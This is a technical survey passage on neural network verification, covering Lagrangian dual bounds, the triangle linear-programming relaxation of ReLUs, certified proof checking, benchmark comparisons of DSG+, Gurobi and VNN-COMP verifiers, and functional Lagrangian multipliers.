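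The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) reimplements it in Imandra, a language and prover that can prove the checker correct. PICID, which builds on Marabou, instead writes proofs in a standard format that an existing program, Carcara, checks with arbitrary precision.

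More than 99% of PICID's proofs were valid. Carcara rejected two proofs on a benchmark of control tasks. In another case, PICID wrongly declared a specification proved, but it marked the proof steps it could not justify, which showed where the error might lie. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, PICID proved 95 specifications, taking 631 seconds on average, and checking a proof took another 503 seconds. NeuralSAT proved 135, taking 76 seconds on average, but produced only 80 proofs. Its own checker, which repeatedly calls a floating-point solver, confirmed 58 of them within the time and memory limits. PICID handles only ReLU networks, and its proofs do not cover the initial simplification of the problem.

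Proof size is another obstacle. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes unused facts from proofs, which made them 37% to 82% smaller and 30% to 88% faster to check, but added 7% to 20% to the verification time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) splits the proof into two parts, one about a simplified network and one showing that the simplified network covers every behavior of the original.

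*TorchLean* (2026) checks bound propagation by using the proof assistant Lean to recompute each bound from an exported certificate, so nobody has to trust the optimiser. A similar checker for the Lagrangian bound would need only interval arithmetic, one multiplication by each transposed weight matrix and the inner maxima. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs of this kind, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

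## Why the best multipliers match the linear programming bound

The best multipliers give a bound of 3 for the two-ReLU network, although its output never exceeds 2. A linear program without multipliers also gives a bound of 3. The best Lagrangian bound equals the linear programming bound for every ReLU network on a box of inputs, as long as both methods use the same activation bounds. Optimising the multipliers for longer therefore cannot give a tighter bound than the linear program.

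### The triangle relaxation

A ReLU whose input $z$ never changes sign is linear, so a linear program can include it exactly. For a ReLU with limits $\ell < 0 < u$, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces the equation $y = \max(z, 0)$ by three inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z - \ell)}{u - \ell}.$$

They describe a triangle with corners $(\ell, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Its two lower sides are the graph of the ReLU, and its upper side joins the ends of the graph. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, because any convex set containing the three corners must contain the whole triangle.

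Applying this to every undetermined ReLU gives the linear program

$$\begin{aligned} \max \quad & c \cdot x^L + d \\ \text{subject to} \quad & z^l = W^l x^l + b^l, \\ & (z^l_k,\, x^{l+1}_k) \in \text{the triangle of neuron } k \text{ in layer } l, \\ & x^0 \in \mathcal{S}_{in}. \end{aligned}$$

For a ReLU that is always on or always off, the triangle shrinks to a line segment.

In the two-ReLU network the limits are $[-2, 2]$, so the upper sides are $y_k \le 1 + z_k/2$. Since $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$, adding them gives

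$$y_1 + y_2 \;\le\; 2 + \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} \;=\; 2 + x_1 \;\le\; 3.$$

The input $(1, 0)$ attains this value. It gives $z = (1, 1)$, where each relaxed ReLU can output 1.5, for a total of 3, whereas the real network outputs 2. With limits of $[-3, 3]$, the relaxed outputs sum to at most $3 + x_1$, which is why the looser limits raised the best dual value to 4.

Ehlers uses the linear program inside a complete verifier. The search fixes the signs of some ReLUs and discards a combination of signs if the program has no solution. Minimising and maximising each neuron's value over the same constraints gives tighter limits, which make the triangles smaller. This procedure can be repeated. Ehlers includes the condition for a counterexample in the constraints, so the limits hold only for inputs that break the rule and need care if reused elsewhere.

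### Replacing each graph by its convex hull

For fixed multipliers, a neuron's inner problem is to maximise $\mu z - \lambda h(z)$. If $y = h(z)$ is the neuron's output, this is the same as maximising the linear function $\mu z - \lambda y$ over the points $(z, y)$ on the graph of $h$.

The maximum stays the same if we maximize over the convex hull of the graph instead of the graph itself. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points on the graph. Because the objective is linear, its value at that point is the same weighted average of its values on the graph, which can't exceed the largest of them. For a ReLU, the hull is a triangle, and the objective's values at the corners are $\mu\ell$, 0 and $(\mu - \lambda)u$, the three candidates in the closed-form solution.

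So the dual function $g$ of the original problem is also the dual function of its layer-wise convex relaxation, in which every activation graph becomes its hull. Weak duality applies to the relaxation as well. If $p_{\text{rel}}$ is its optimum, then for all multipliers

$$p^* \;\le\; p_{\text{rel}} \;\le\; g(\lambda, \mu).$$

We can therefore stop optimising if we find a state that satisfies the relaxation's constraints and has a positive violation, because such a state means that no multipliers can prove the rule with the current activation bounds. The state above with a total of 3 shows this for the rule that the two-ReLU network's output is at most 2.5.

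### Why some multipliers reach the optimum

It remains to show that the lowest value of $g$ is no higher than $p_{\text{rel}}$. Suppose that $g$ attains its minimum, as it does for a ReLU network on a box. Several states usually maximise the Lagrangian there, with different errors in the layer equations. Because $g$ is a maximum of linear functions, some weighted average of these errors must be zero at the minimum. (Otherwise a small step would lower all the competing maxima at once.)

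We now average the states with the same weights, including each neuron's output $y = h(z)$. The layer equations are linear in $x$, $z$ and $y$, so the averaged state satisfies all of them. Each averaged pair $(z, y)$ lies in the hull of its neuron's graph. The averaged state is therefore feasible for the relaxation. Its Lagrangian equals the minimum of $g$, since every state in the average had that value. Its Lagrangian also equals its violation, because it has no errors in the layer equations. So $p_{\text{rel}}$ is at least the minimum of $g$, and the two are equal.

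At the best multipliers of the two-ReLU network, $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, the maximising states can have input $(1, 0)$ and either $z_k = -2$ or $z_k = 2$:

| | $z_k$ | Output $y_k$ | Error in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight ¼ | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Weight ¾ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The average is the solution of the linear program.

The gap between 3 and 2 comes from relaxing the neurons separately. The average gives $z_k = 2$ a weight of ¾ for both neurons, but in the real network $z_1 = 2$ occurs only at the input $(1, 1)$, where $z_2 = 0$. The pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ that the network can produce form the diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$, while the activation bounds allow the whole square around it. Liu and colleagues make the general point that separate triangles are not the tightest convex relaxation of a layer with several nodes, because they drop the dependencies between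 the nodes. The convex hull of the network's true states would give exactly 2, since the violation is a linear function of the state. Maximising over that hull is as hard as the original problem, but some relaxations recover part of the dependence.

### Nonconvex input sets

Replacing a nonconvex input set, such as the few-pixel changes, with its convex hull also leaves $g$ unchanged. The best multipliers then give the same bound as a relaxation that allows every input in the hull.

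This can lose a lot even when the set is tiny. Suppose that exactly one of two switches is on, so the only allowed inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the network computes

$$-\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) - \max(x_2 - x_1, 0) = -|x_1 - x_2|.$$

Both inputs give $-1$. The hull also contains $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the output is 0. With activation bounds of $[-1, 1]$, the dual function is

$$g(\mu) = |\mu_1 - \mu_2| + \sum_{k=1}^{2} \max(-\mu_k,\; 0,\; \mu_k - 1).$$

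Every term is at least 0, so the bound is at least 0 for any multipliers. Running the network on the two inputs would answer the question immediately.

### The formal results and their conditions

Dvijotham and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if every activation is a ReLU, minimising $g$ is equivalent to solving the dual of Ehlers's linear program. The proof starts from the program and assigns multipliers to the inequalities of each undetermined ReLU, with $\lambda_a \ge 0$ for the two lower sides of the triangle together and $\lambda_b \ge 0$ for the upper side. The neuron's output is multiplied only by the difference $\lambda = \lambda_a - \lambda_b$, which can have either sign. For a given $\lambda$, the bound is lowest when the smaller of the two multipliers is zero. The neuron's term is then $\max(\mu\ell, 0, (\mu - \lambda)u)$, as before, and the dual has no sign condition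 on $\lambda$.

Salman and colleagues extend the result to other activations, assuming a convex input set. They relax a layer by bounding its activation below with a convex function and above with a concave function.

- Theorem 4.1 is a strong duality result. If the lower and upper functions have finite Lipschitz constants between the activation bounds, the relaxation and its dual have the same optimal value.
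- Theorem 4.2 compares two duals. If each layer is *non-interactive*, meaning that no input of the layer affects more than one of its outputs, the dual of the original nonconvex problem has the same best value as the dual of the tightest layer-wise relaxation.

The paper's Corollary 4.3 combines the two and lists ReLU, step functions, ELU, sigmoid, tanh, polynomials and max-pooling with disjoint windows as examples. The result is somewhat surprising, because one might expect the dual of the exact problem to give a tighter bound than the dual of a relaxation. The corollary also covers nonlinear specifications, since a specification written as an extra layer has a single output and is therefore non-interactive.

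The condition on layers makes the hull easy to describe, with one lower and one upper function per output, but the averaging argument works without that condition. For an interactive layer such as softmax, the best multipliers give the same bound as the relaxation that uses the hull of the whole layer's graph, provided that the program solves the layer's joint inner problem exactly.

Textbook proofs of strong duality usually rely on Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the nonlinear inequalities strictly. Salman and colleagues avoid this condition because it can fail here. For example, if all the weights into a ReLU are zero and its bias is $-1$, then its input $z$ is always $-1$. With loose limits of $[-1, 1]$ on $z$, the only permitted point is a corner of the triangle, so no permitted point lies strictly inside.

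The proof of Theorem 4.1 also includes the conclusion that some multipliers attain the optimum, which is not always true. Suppose that the inputs fill the unit disc, the objective is $x_2$, and branch and bound has reached the case $z_1 = x_1 - 1 \ge 0$. Only the input $(1, 0)$ satisfies it, so the optimum is 0. With the multiplier $-m$ on this equation and $-1$ on $z_2 = x_2$, the bound is $\sqrt{m^2 + 1} - m$. It approaches 0 as $m$ grows, but no multipliers reach 0. This part of the proof fails because activation limits can cut off part of the set being perturbed. The optimal values are still equal, by a standard minimax theorem for closed and bounded sets, so in practice the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

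Max-pooling needs a separate remark. Dvijotham and colleagues write that their method reduces to Ehlers's program for piecewise linear networks, but this is true only for ReLUs. For a pool with inputs $z_i \ge \ell_i$, Ehlers uses

$$y \ge z_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad y \le \sum_i z_i - \sum_i \ell_i + \max_i \ell_i.$$

With $z_1 \in [0, 2]$ and $z_2 \in [-1, 1]$, these inequalities allow an output of 2 at $(0, 1)$, although the pool returns 1. The convex hull allows only 1 there, because $(0, 1)$ is a corner of the box. Ehlers calls these the tightest linear constraints, which is correct if only the lower limits are known. Since the Lagrangian bound also uses the upper limits, its best value can be lower than that of Ehlers's linear program.

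### Sigmoid and tanh

For a sigmoid or tanh, the matching relaxation is convex but not a linear program, because part of the hull's boundary is curved. De Palma and colleagues work out the shape for the sigmoid. If the slope of the sigmoid at $u$ is at least the slope of the chord between the two ends, the upper boundary is that chord. Otherwise, it starts as a straight line from $(\ell, \sigma(\ell))$ that touches the sigmoid at a point $t > 0$, where

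$$\sigma'(t) = \frac{\sigma(t) - \sigma(\ell)}{t - \ell},$$

and from there it follows the sigmoid itself. (If $\ell$ is already to the right of the touching point, there is no straight part.) The equation for $t$ has no closed-form solution, but bisection solves it.

On $[-3, 3]$, the line touches the curve at $t \approx 1.26$ and has slope 0.17. The lower boundary is the mirror image, following the sigmoid up to about $-1.26$ and then a straight line to the right end.

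Describing a curved boundary exactly takes infinitely many linear inequalities. A linear program with finitely many of them uses a set that contains the hull, so its optimum is at least as high as the best dual value. Adding more tangent lines narrows the difference but makes the program larger.

Computing the Lagrangian bound does not require the hull's boundary, because the closed-form solutions of the inner problems already give the maximum over the hull. Salman and colleagues therefore recommend the dual of the original problem when the hull is not piecewise linear. For ReLU networks, they consider both approaches workable, since a standard solver can handle either linear program.

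### Best multipliers, early iterates and fixed slopes

The theorems concern only the minimum of $g$. A run that stops early returns a higher bound. A fixed-slope method such as CROWN may also return a higher bound, because it is equivalent to evaluating $g$ once at the multipliers from its backward pass.

Three small networks show how these numbers can differ. The first is the two-ReLU network, whose output we call $o$. The second is the one-input example from the comparison of starting points. The third feeds $o$ into another ReLU, with the exact limits $[-1, 1]$ on $o - 1$.

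| | $o$ | $\tfrac12\max(x+1, 0) - \max(x, 0)$ | $\max(o - 1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Linear program and best multipliers | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All multipliers zero | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| CROWN's slopes | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Slope $u/(u - \ell)$ throughout | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A poor result from fixed slopes therefore does not mean that the linear program would also fail. As Kern and colleagues note, linear bounds that are optimal for each neuron may still not give the tightest bound for the whole network. But if the linear program cannot prove a ReLU specification, no fixed-slope method with the same activation bounds can prove it either. According to Salman and colleagues, the fixed-slope methods also include DeepPoly, which gives the same bounds as CROWN, and Fast-Lin and DeepZ, which share the slope $u/(u - \ell)$.

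Two duals with the same best value can also give different bounds before they reach it. For ReLU networks, De Palma and colleagues prove that their decomposed dual has the same optimum as the 2018 dual. They also prove that its bound is at least as tight at any given $\mu$, because it amounts to using the best $\lambda$ for that $\mu$.

### The constrained dual of the same program

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, start from the same linear program but keep a nonnegative dual variable for each side of every triangle. These variables must satisfy equations that link neighbouring layers. A backward pass satisfies the equations and leaves one free slope between 0 and 1 for each undetermined ReLU, which Wong and Kolter fix at $u/(u - \ell)$. Any slopes in this range give a valid bound, but optimising them is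 nonconvex because the backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive layers together. The unconstrained dual avoids this nonconvexity by giving each layer its own free multipliers.

The two formulations can also differ in their best values. Wong and Kolter present their backward pass with free slopes as the dual of the linear program, but their proof assumes that the upper side of a triangle and one of its lower sides never both hold with equality. Both do at the corners $(\ell, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The third network in the table is a counterexample. Its $\lambda$ is negative at every ReLU, so the backward pass has no free slopes and can only return 1.5. The linear program gives 1, since the triangle of the last ReLU forces $o - 1 \le 1$, and the unconstrained dual reaches 1 with all its multipliers at zero. This difference arises only when the activation bounds are tighter than the relaxation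 of the earlier layers implies. Wong and Kolter compute their activation bounds from that relaxation, so their algorithm is not affected, but verifiers that take tighter bounds from another method or from branch and bound can be.

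## Measured tightness and running time against linear programming

The best multipliers for a ReLU network give the linear programming bound, but only experiments can show how quickly an optimiser gets close to that bound and how far the bound lies above the true worst violation. Experiments published between 2018 and 2021 suggest that an optimiser running on a graphics processor gets close quickly, and that the gap between the bound and the true worst violation depends heavily on how the network was trained.

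### Sigmoid and tanh classifiers in 2018

Dvijotham and colleagues tested their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, letting an attacker change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. They chose sigmoid and tanh networks because on ReLU networks the method would only reproduce Ehlers's linear program, so the 2018 paper does not compare running times with a linear programming solver.

The optimiser ran for up to 300 seconds on each pair of an image and a wrong label. With nine wrong labels, one image could take 45 minutes, and a test set of 10,000 images could take 312 days on a single machine. The verifier gave an upper bound on the adversarial error rate, and an attack based on L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method for smooth functions, gave the lower bound.

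The comparison was with the semidefinite method of Raghunathan and colleagues, which handles only networks with one hidden layer. That method runs once per pair of labels instead of once per image, so its total running time was divided by the number of test images.

For changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness levels, the dual bound on the error rate nearly matched the error rate found by the attack. The semidefinite bound was informative only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons. The paper reports these results only as curves.

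Nearly tight bounds are to be expected at small radii, because a small input set gives narrow activation bounds and a sigmoid is almost straight over a narrow interval. The sigmoid differs from the straight line between its endpoints by at most 0.0005 over an interval of width 0.2, and by at most about 0.05 over an interval of width 2. The convex hull of the curve is therefore very thin over a narrow interval, so relaxing each layer loosens the bounds only slightly.

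A radius of 2 levels is also much smaller than the 26 levels (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) that others were using for MNIST in 2018. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that Raghunathan and colleagues, and Kolter and Wong, had stronger results at the larger radius. Those results were for networks trained to make the verification bound small, whereas the 2018 dual was applied to networks that had not been trained this way.

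In a second experiment, they verified MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with several layers, trained to resist the L-BFGS attack. They describe the CIFAR-10 bounds as the first nontrivial ones to their knowledge. The group makes the same claim about the network in its paper on learned verifiers. They also call the CIFAR-10 classifier rather poor, so the result mainly showed that the computation could handle a network for colour images.

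### DSG+ against Gurobi in 2021

De Palma and colleagues made the missing comparison in 2021. They ran the 2018 dual on ReLU networks under the name DSG+, using Adam as the optimiser and starting from CROWN's multipliers. They also solved the corresponding linear programs to optimality with Gurobi, so they could measure how far each method's bound was from the optimum.

The first test used a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 6,244 ReLUs, trained against attacks with a radius of 8/255. Bounds were computed for a radius of 12/255. Every method used the same activation bounds, so any gap between a method's bound and Gurobi's came only from the choice of multipliers.

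For each image they computed upper bounds on nine differences, each the correct label's score minus a wrong label's score. Proving robustness requires lower bounds on these differences, to show that the correct label's score stays highest. The two problems have the same form, so the running times are still informative, but the test doesn't measure how many images DSG+ could prove robust.

The dual methods ran on one Nvidia Titan V graphics card and Gurobi on four CPU cores. To save time, Gurobi started each of an image's nine linear programs from the solution of the previous one. The running times therefore reflect differences in hardware as well as in algorithms. De Palma and colleagues attribute a big part of the dual methods' advantage to how well these methods suit graphics processors.

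Interval arithmetic was the fastest method, but its bounds were always very loose. CROWN's bounds were much tighter on average. The iterative dual methods took about a thousand times as long as CROWN, and a few iterations were enough to remove CROWN's loosest bounds. Gurobi was by far the slowest.

Stopping Gurobi early made its bounds significantly worse but hardly reduced its running time, because it stopped only at the end of a dual simplex iteration, and a single iteration takes a long time. De Palma and colleagues had set its time limit to the time that 400 iterations of their proximal method took.

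DSG+ was not the best of the dual methods, since Lagrangian decomposition gives bounds at least as tight from the same $\mu$.

### Inside branch and bound

In branch and bound, the total time to settle every case matters, so a faster method can be better even if its bounds are looser.

De Palma and colleagues tested this on three CIFAR-10 networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method, with 100 problems for each network. Each problem consisted of an image, one wrong label and a radius. The radii came from an existing benchmark and had been chosen by binary search to make the problems moderately hard for BaBSR, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier that uses Gurobi. The results therefore don't represent typical images, many of which would be either easy or too hard for every method.

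In the table, "propagation" means the better of the bounds from CROWN and from Wong and Kolter's method. Each run had a one-hour limit, and a timeout counts as 3,600 seconds in the average.

| Network | Bounding method | Average time | Average number of subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3,172 ReLUs) | DSG+ | 813 s | 135,686 | 20% |
| | Gurobi | 1,352 s | 7,014 | 25% |
| | Propagation | 2,418 s | 725,628 | 66% |
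| Wide (6,244 ReLUs) | DSG+ | 639 s | 73,592 | 13% |
| | Gurobi | 1,237 s | 2,737 | 17% |
| | Propagation | 3,043 s | 736,415 | 84% |
| Deep (6,756 ReLUs) | DSG+ | 257 s | 21,929 | 4% |
| | Gurobi | 783 s | 848 | 7% |
| | Propagation | 2,055 s | 382,353 | 53% |

On the Base network, DSG+ visited about 19 times as many subproblems as Gurobi but still finished sooner, because it processed them about 32 times as fast. Dividing the averages gives about 167 subproblems per second for DSG+ and about 5 for Gurobi. DSG+ ran on a graphics card (a Titan Xp in this test) that worked on 300 subproblems at once, while Gurobi divided its subproblems among six processor cores. DSG+ also started each subproblem from its parent's multipliers and ran only 260 iterations. It didn't need the optimum, because any bound that proves the rule for a subproblem settles it, and if the bound is too loose, the search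 splits the subproblem again.

The looser bounds explain only part of the factor of 19 in subproblems. Timeouts account for 720 of the 813 seconds in the DSG+ average. The 80 problems that DSG+ solved took about 116 seconds each, and the 75 that Gurobi solved took about 603 seconds each. If each method worked at a constant rate, these times correspond to roughly 19,000 subproblems per solved problem for DSG+ and 3,100 for Gurobi, a ratio of about six. The rest of the difference comes from problems that neither method could finish, on which DSG+ got through more subproblems within the hour.

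The speed advantage of DSG+ over Gurobi grew with network size. Per subproblem, DSG+ was about 52 times faster on the Wide network and 79 times faster on the Deep one.

Propagation handled about 300 subproblems per second on the Base network, less than twice as many as DSG+, although a CROWN pass alone takes about a thousandth of the time of a dual run. This is probably because the verifier recomputed the limits on hidden neurons after every split, whichever method bounded the output. Propagation therefore saved little time per subproblem, and its bounds were too loose to close enough of them. De Palma and colleagues add that, unlike the iterative methods, it can't carry multipliers over from a parent subproblem to its children.

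Better dual solvers reduced running time further, but changing the rest of the search reduced it more. Replacing DSG+ with the proximal method cut the average time on the Deep network from 257 to 207 seconds. BaDNB, the complete verifier that De Palma and colleagues built around this method, took 10.5 seconds. Most of the improvement came from a better choice of which ReLU to split. BaDNB picks up to two candidates per layer with a quick score, bounds both cases of each candidate by propagation, and splits the ReLU whose weaker case has the best bound.

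The experiments also covered two larger CIFAR-10 networks, trained with a different method, COLT. On the larger one, which has 49,411 ReLUs, BaDNB timed out on 14% of 56 problems, while the verifier that used Gurobi to solve linear programs timed out on 36%. Gurobi timed out on 38% when given the exact mixed-integer program instead, so the verifier's specialised search gave it almost no advantage.

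### How tight the linear program itself is

Faster solvers don't change the optimum of the linear program. In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured how far that optimum is from the true value. They solved linear programs to optimality for the outputs and for the lower and upper limits of every hidden neuron, which gives the tightest bound possible when each ReLU is relaxed to its own triangle. The Lagrangian dual cannot give a tighter bound, even if it is used to tighten all the activation bounds too.

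They compared this full linear program with a greedy dual, Wong and Kolter's backward pass with fixed slopes. They bounded the true error from above with an exact mixed-integer solver, limited to one hour, and from below with a projected gradient descent attack. The table compares two MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.1. Every figure is a share of test images, and the last three rows are upper bounds on the error any attack could cause.

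| | Trained against attacks | Trained to be verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Error without an attack | 3.33% | 4.09% |
| Error under attack | 15.86% | 13.39% |
| Lower bound from the exact solver | 16.25% | 14.45% |
| Upper bound from the exact solver | 34.37% | 14.45% |
| Full linear program | 61.59% | 17.24% |
| Greedy dual | 71.34% | 18.32% |

For the network trained against attacks, the true error is only known to be between 16.25% and 34.37%, because the exact solver ran out of time on some images. The linear program can't certify an error below 61.59%, so it fails to certify at least 27% of the test images even though the network is robust on them. Optimising the multipliers can lower the greedy dual's certified error by at most 9.75 percentage points, however long the optimiser runs.

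The bounds are much tighter on the second network, which was trained to minimise Wong and Kolter's bound. The exact solver finished on every image. The linear program comes within 3 percentage points of the true error, and even the greedy dual comes within 4. This network probably has far fewer ReLUs whose sign the activation bounds leave open, which would help both the relaxation and the exact solver. Its error without an attack is slightly higher than the first network's, but it is more robust, since its true error of 14.45% is below the first network's lower bound.

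A network can have close bounds and still be too inaccurate to be useful, though. At a radius of 0.3, the linear program certified an error of at most 60.17% for a network trained to be verifiable, whose true error was 59.85%. The network misclassified 39% of the images even without an attack.

Ordinary training produced loose bounds even at small radii. At a radius of 0.02, the attack succeeded on 10.06% of images and the exact solver's upper bound was 13.48%, compared with 26.41% for the full linear program and 35.11% for the greedy dual.

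Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest radius each method could certify, using ten images per dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For MNIST networks trained to be verifiable, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10 it was between 1.5 and 2 for every kind of training. Part of this gap may arise because the attack can miss the smallest harmful change.

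The experiments solved around 100 million linear programs, each in seconds, and took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. Salman and colleagues estimate that ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons would take one node about 11 days. They used the open-source solver ECOS and didn't simplify neurons of fixed sign, so a better implementation would have been faster. It would not have changed the linear program's certified errors, which depend only on the network and the relaxation. Newer solvers could, however, narrow the range for the exact error.

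### What verifiers use in 2025 and 2026

The leading verifiers mostly compute bounds by propagation or by tracking sets of possible values through the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks seven tools and includes their developers' descriptions. The top six were:

| Place | Verifier | Main method for bounds | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
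| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bound propagation with optimised slopes | With graphics processor |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Over-approximation inside an SMT-style search, with Gurobi for linear programs | With graphics processor |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes | Without |
| 4 | CORA | Zonotopes | With graphics processor |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets | With graphics processor |
| 6 | nnenum | Star sets, with linear programs | Without |

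A zonotope is the image of a box under a linear map plus a shift, and computing its bounds takes only additions and multiplications. A star set replaces the box with a region defined by linear inequalities, so computing its exact bounds requires solving linear programs.

The organisers offered machines of equal cost, such as one with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card or one with 64 virtual processors and no card. This is fairer than the 2021 comparison of one graphics card with a few processor cores. PyRAT came third without using a graphics card. The scoring gave no bonus for speed within the time limit. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT competed again in 2026.

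None of these six descriptions mentions running the 2018 dual. They are short, so some verifiers may still use it, but it is not the standard bounding method in the competition. The most similar method there is α,β-CROWN, whose ordinary propagation bounds for ReLU networks are values of the same dual function. It optimises slopes instead of choosing every multiplier separately, which restricts the multipliers but leaves far fewer numbers to adjust.

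α,β-CROWN can also adjust the slopes for hidden neurons and for the output together, which tightens the activation bounds during the optimisation. Its bound can therefore be lower than the optimum of a linear program that keeps the initial limits. The limit that Salman and colleagues measured still applies until the verifier splits the problem or adds constraints that link several neurons. α,β-CROWN does both, and for some smaller networks it uses a mixed-integer program.

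Updating the limits on the hidden neurons after every split is still usually too slow. Zhou and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* that repeating the full propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Their faster variant uses the constraints from the splits to shrink the box of inputs, then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds on the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds. On some benchmarks, their techniques reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%.

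Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, write that verifiers still typically solve the linear program with either a linear programming solver or a strategy based on duality. They supplement the separate triangles with inequalities that involve several neurons at once. Generating these for the whole network would take too long, so they use branch and bound's rules for choosing splits to select a few neurons. On fully connected MNIST networks, this let the verifier Marabou solve 49% more problems while reducing its running time by 17%.

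The 2021 comparison with Gurobi also does not show how the dual would compare with a linear programming solver that runs on a graphics processor. First-order methods such as the primal–dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) are suitable for such a solver, and the tutorial by Tao and colleagues implements methods of this kind in the deep learning framework PyTorch. PDHG takes a small step in the network's variables, moves them back inside their limits, and then takes a step in the multipliers. A subgradient method instead fully solves the inner problems before each multiplier step. Both methods mainly require multiplying by the weight matrices and their transposes.

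A verifier could get a valid bound at any step of a PDHG run by evaluating $g$ at the run's multipliers for the layer equations, although the objective value of an unfinished run is not itself a valid bound. None of the timing comparisons above includes a PDHG run, so the advantage that DSG+ had over Gurobi may not carry over to PDHG.

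## Tighter bounds from functional and quadratic multipliers

An ordinary multiplier applies the same weight to every unit of error in a layer equation, whatever the neuron's value. With such multipliers, the bound for a ReLU network cannot fall below the optimum of the linear program. In their functional Lagrangian, Berrada and colleagues let the weight vary by replacing each multiplier with a function of a layer's activations.

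### From numbers to functions

Write the network as $K$ steps $x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k)$, where $x_0$ is the input and each step covers one or more layers, and let $\psi(x_K)$ be the violation. For each step, choose any function $\lambda_{k+1}$ and add to the objective

$$\lambda_{k+1}(f_k(x_k)) - \lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1}).$$

This difference is zero whenever $x_{k+1}$ is what the network computes from $x_k$. Collecting the terms that contain each $x_k$ gives the dual function

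$$\begin{aligned} g(\lambda) = {} & \max_{x_0 \in \mathcal{S}_{in}} \lambda_1(f_0(x_0)) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max_{x_k} \big[\lambda_{k+1}(f_k(x_k)) - \lambda_k(x_k)\big] \\ & + \max_{x_K} \big[\psi(x_K) - \lambda_K(x_K)\big], \end{aligned}$$

where each $x_k$ stays within its activation bounds. The earlier proof of weak duality still works: a true state remains feasible, and all the added terms are zero there. So $g(\lambda) \ge p^*$ for any functions at all. Linear functions, $\lambda(z) = -\mu \cdot z$ in the earlier notation, give back the 2018 dual.

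By Theorem 1 of the paper, one choice of multipliers makes the bound exact. It sets $\lambda_K = \psi$ and defines the others backwards by $\lambda_k(x) = \lambda_{k+1}(f_k(x))$, so that $\lambda_k(x)$ is the violation that the rest of the network would produce from $x$. Every term except the first is then zero, and the first is the largest violation over all allowed inputs.

The two-ReLU network has one step, from the input to $z = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$, and we again bound the output $\max(z_1, 0) + \max(z_2, 0)$ itself:

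| $\lambda(z)$ | Input term | Term for $z$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $(z_1 + z_2)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $(z_1 + z_2)/2 + (z_1^2 + z_2^2)/5$ | 1.8 | 0.625 | 2.425 |
| $\max(z_1, 0) + \max(z_2, 0)$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The second row gives the best bound that linear multipliers can achieve. The bound in the third row proves that the output never exceeds 2.5, which linear multipliers cannot prove. Changing the coefficient from $\tfrac15$ to $1/\sqrt{32}$ lowers the bound slightly, to $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.414$.

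In the last row, the input term is the original verification problem, so evaluating this exact bound is as hard as verifying the network. The quadratic row is easy to evaluate only because the rows of $W^0$ are orthogonal, so its input term, $x_1 + \tfrac25(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, splits into one problem per coordinate. For general weights the products $x_i x_j$ remain, and maximising such a quadratic over a box is NP-hard. Richer functions can tighten the bound, but they make the inner problems harder to solve.

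### Random weights and random inputs

The functional Lagrangian also handles specifications that involve randomness. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights follow a probability distribution, and predictions average over it. A dropout network switches off random neurons each time it runs. The input may also be random, for example because of sensor noise, and we may know only that its distribution belongs to some set $\mathcal{P}_0$. A probabilistic specification requires $\psi$, now a function of the output's distribution, to be at most zero for every input distribution in $\mathcal{P}_0$.

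A random layer turns an activation $x$ into a distribution $\pi_k(x)$, so the dual function replaces $\lambda_{k+1}(f_k(x))$ with the average of $\lambda_{k+1}(y)$ over $y \sim \pi_k(x)$. The first maximum is over the distributions in $\mathcal{P}_0$. For each hidden layer, the objective is linear in the distribution of $x_k$, so it is enough to search over single vectors. If the rule limits an expected value $\mathbb{E}[c(y)]$, the bound is still exact when $\lambda_K = c$ and each earlier $\lambda_k(x)$ is the average of $\lambda_{k+1}(y)$ over $y \sim \pi_k(x)$.

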